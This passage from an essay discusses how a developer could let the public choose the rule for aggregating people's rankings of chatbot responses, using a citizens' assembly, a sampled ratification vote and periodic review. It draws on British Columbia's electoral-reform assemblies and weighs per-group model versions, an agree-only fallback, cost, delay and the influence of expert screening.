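2. The organizer draws 150 people at random from the affected population and pays them to meet for six weekends. They study how each rule would have handled past rankings, with the topics hidden and the principles explained in plain language. A third of the members can put a rule back on the menu. The assembly narrows the menu to two rules and picks one by simple majority.
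3. A separate random sample of 2,000 affected people votes on whether to replace the developer's current rule with the assembly's choice. A simple majority decides. If the answer is no, the assembly has three months to propose something else.
4. The developer applies the winning rule to rankings that it collects after the vote. It publishes the data, and it can refuse a result only if the result is unlawful or dangerous.
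5. After two years a new assembly reviews the rule, and a simple majority of a new sample can replace it. Before then, a change takes two thirds.

The second sample is needed because 150 people who have spent six weekends on voting rules no longer resemble the public. If they can't persuade people who have heard only a short explanation, the public may be reluctant to accept the rule later. With 2,000 voters, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so 57.69% in favor would be good evidence that a majority of the whole population supports the rule.

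The higher threshold in the fifth step ends at the review so that people can correct a bad first choice. In British Columbia, the high threshold applied to the first vote and protected a system that the assembly had rejected by 142 votes to 11.

Some people who wrote to British Columbia's committee in 2025 suggested using a new system for two elections before voting on whether to keep it. This is hard for a province, which has to run real elections under the new system. A developer could apply both the old and new rules to the same rankings for six months and show the 2,000 voters where the answers differed.

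The vote would put the scheme at level 3 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, and the automatic review would raise it to level 4. It would reach level 5 only if the public could also change the thresholds, the dates and how the organizer is appointed. Somebody would still have to write the first version, and a legislature would have a better claim to do that than the developer.

### Different systems for different groups

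If people don't all need the same answer from a chatbot, they may not need a common rule for combining their input. A developer could tune several versions and let each group use the one it likes.

In the essay example, suppose the six people who want the chatbot to decline get one version of it, and the other 13 share another. Among those 13, both Borda and a Condorcet rule pick a, the essay with a note on objections. Ten of the 19 people then get their favorite response, compared with four if everyone gets a.

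But somebody still has to choose the rule. Plurality would give the group of 13 the essay as asked, because five of them rank it first. Somebody also has to justify offering two versions instead of four, and decide which version new users get by default.

Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should ideally make most decisions about their own use of AI. They make exceptions for decisions that affect other people or society, and for cases where people's quick choices differ greatly from what they would want after reflection. They also point out that switching between AI systems can be hard, particularly when a system is built into a device or service. Separate versions therefore suit a writing assistant much better than a system that screens job applicants, because the applicants would not get to choose the version.

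### Acting only where the rules agree

A more cautious developer could choose to follow the public's rankings only when every rule under consideration picks the same answer, so that nobody could blame the result on the choice among those rules.

When the rules disagree, the chatbot still has to do something. All four rules disagree in the essay example. Declining is the obvious fallback, but it is also one of the four responses, so a developer that treats it as neutral gives the decision to the six who wanted it.

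The fallback could also apply quite often. Diss, Louichi and colleagues calculated that Borda, plurality and antiplurality all agree only about 52% of the time. Anyone who likes the fallback can make it apply more often by adding rules to the menu. For example, among the 13 people who don't want a refusal, Borda and the Condorcet rule agree on the essay with a note, but adding plurality breaks that agreement, so the fallback applies.

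Where every rule gives the same answer, the developer can adopt it without waiting for a meta-vote on which rule to use. The assembly can then concentrate on the cases where the choice of rule changes the answer.

### Cost, delay and the power to screen

British Columbia's 2018 referendum had a budget of $14.6 million, according to the Tri-City News, or about $4.40 for each of the 3.3 million registered voters. At that rate, a vote of a billion chatbot users would cost more than $4 billion. Sampling avoids most of this expense. A large AI company could afford to pay 150 people for six weekends, but a charity that uses AI to distribute food probably couldn't. The charity might do better to borrow a rule that an assembly had already chosen for a similar purpose.

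Delay is harder to avoid. British Columbia took two years to get from setting up its assembly to holding the referendum, and AI products can change completely in that time. Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be very slow but think that investment in better methods would help. A developer can use a provisional rule until the process finishes. This removes the urgency, but a developer that likes the provisional rule then has a reason to delay the final decision. The scheme would therefore need a deadline that someone outside the company could enforce.

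Dividing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible for a bad result. The developer can blame the assembly, and the assembly can say that it chose the best rule the experts offered. Publishing each party's decisions and reasons makes it harder to shift blame.

The most serious objection is that whoever screens the rules keeps considerable power. In the essay example, plurality is the only one of the four rules that leads the chatbot to decline, so experts who remove it make a refusal much less likely before anyone votes. The experts may have excellent reasons unrelated to abortion, but the six people who wanted a refusal might suspect otherwise, so the screening should be finished before anyone sees the rankings.

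Allowing the assembly to restore a rule limits this power only partly, because its members learn about the rules from experts. The No Proportional Representation BC Society made a similar complaint to the province's committee in 2025, that academic advisers can influence citizens' assemblies. There is some reason to take this seriously. New Zealand's voters preferred MMP to STV by about four to one in 1992, after a Royal Commission had recommended MMP. British Columbia's assembly studied both systems and preferred STV by the same margin. The two places differ in many ways, and the assembly's members had their own reasons, including a wish to weaken party control over candidates. But a developer that hired only one set of teachers could not rule out that a different set would have led the assembly to a different rule.
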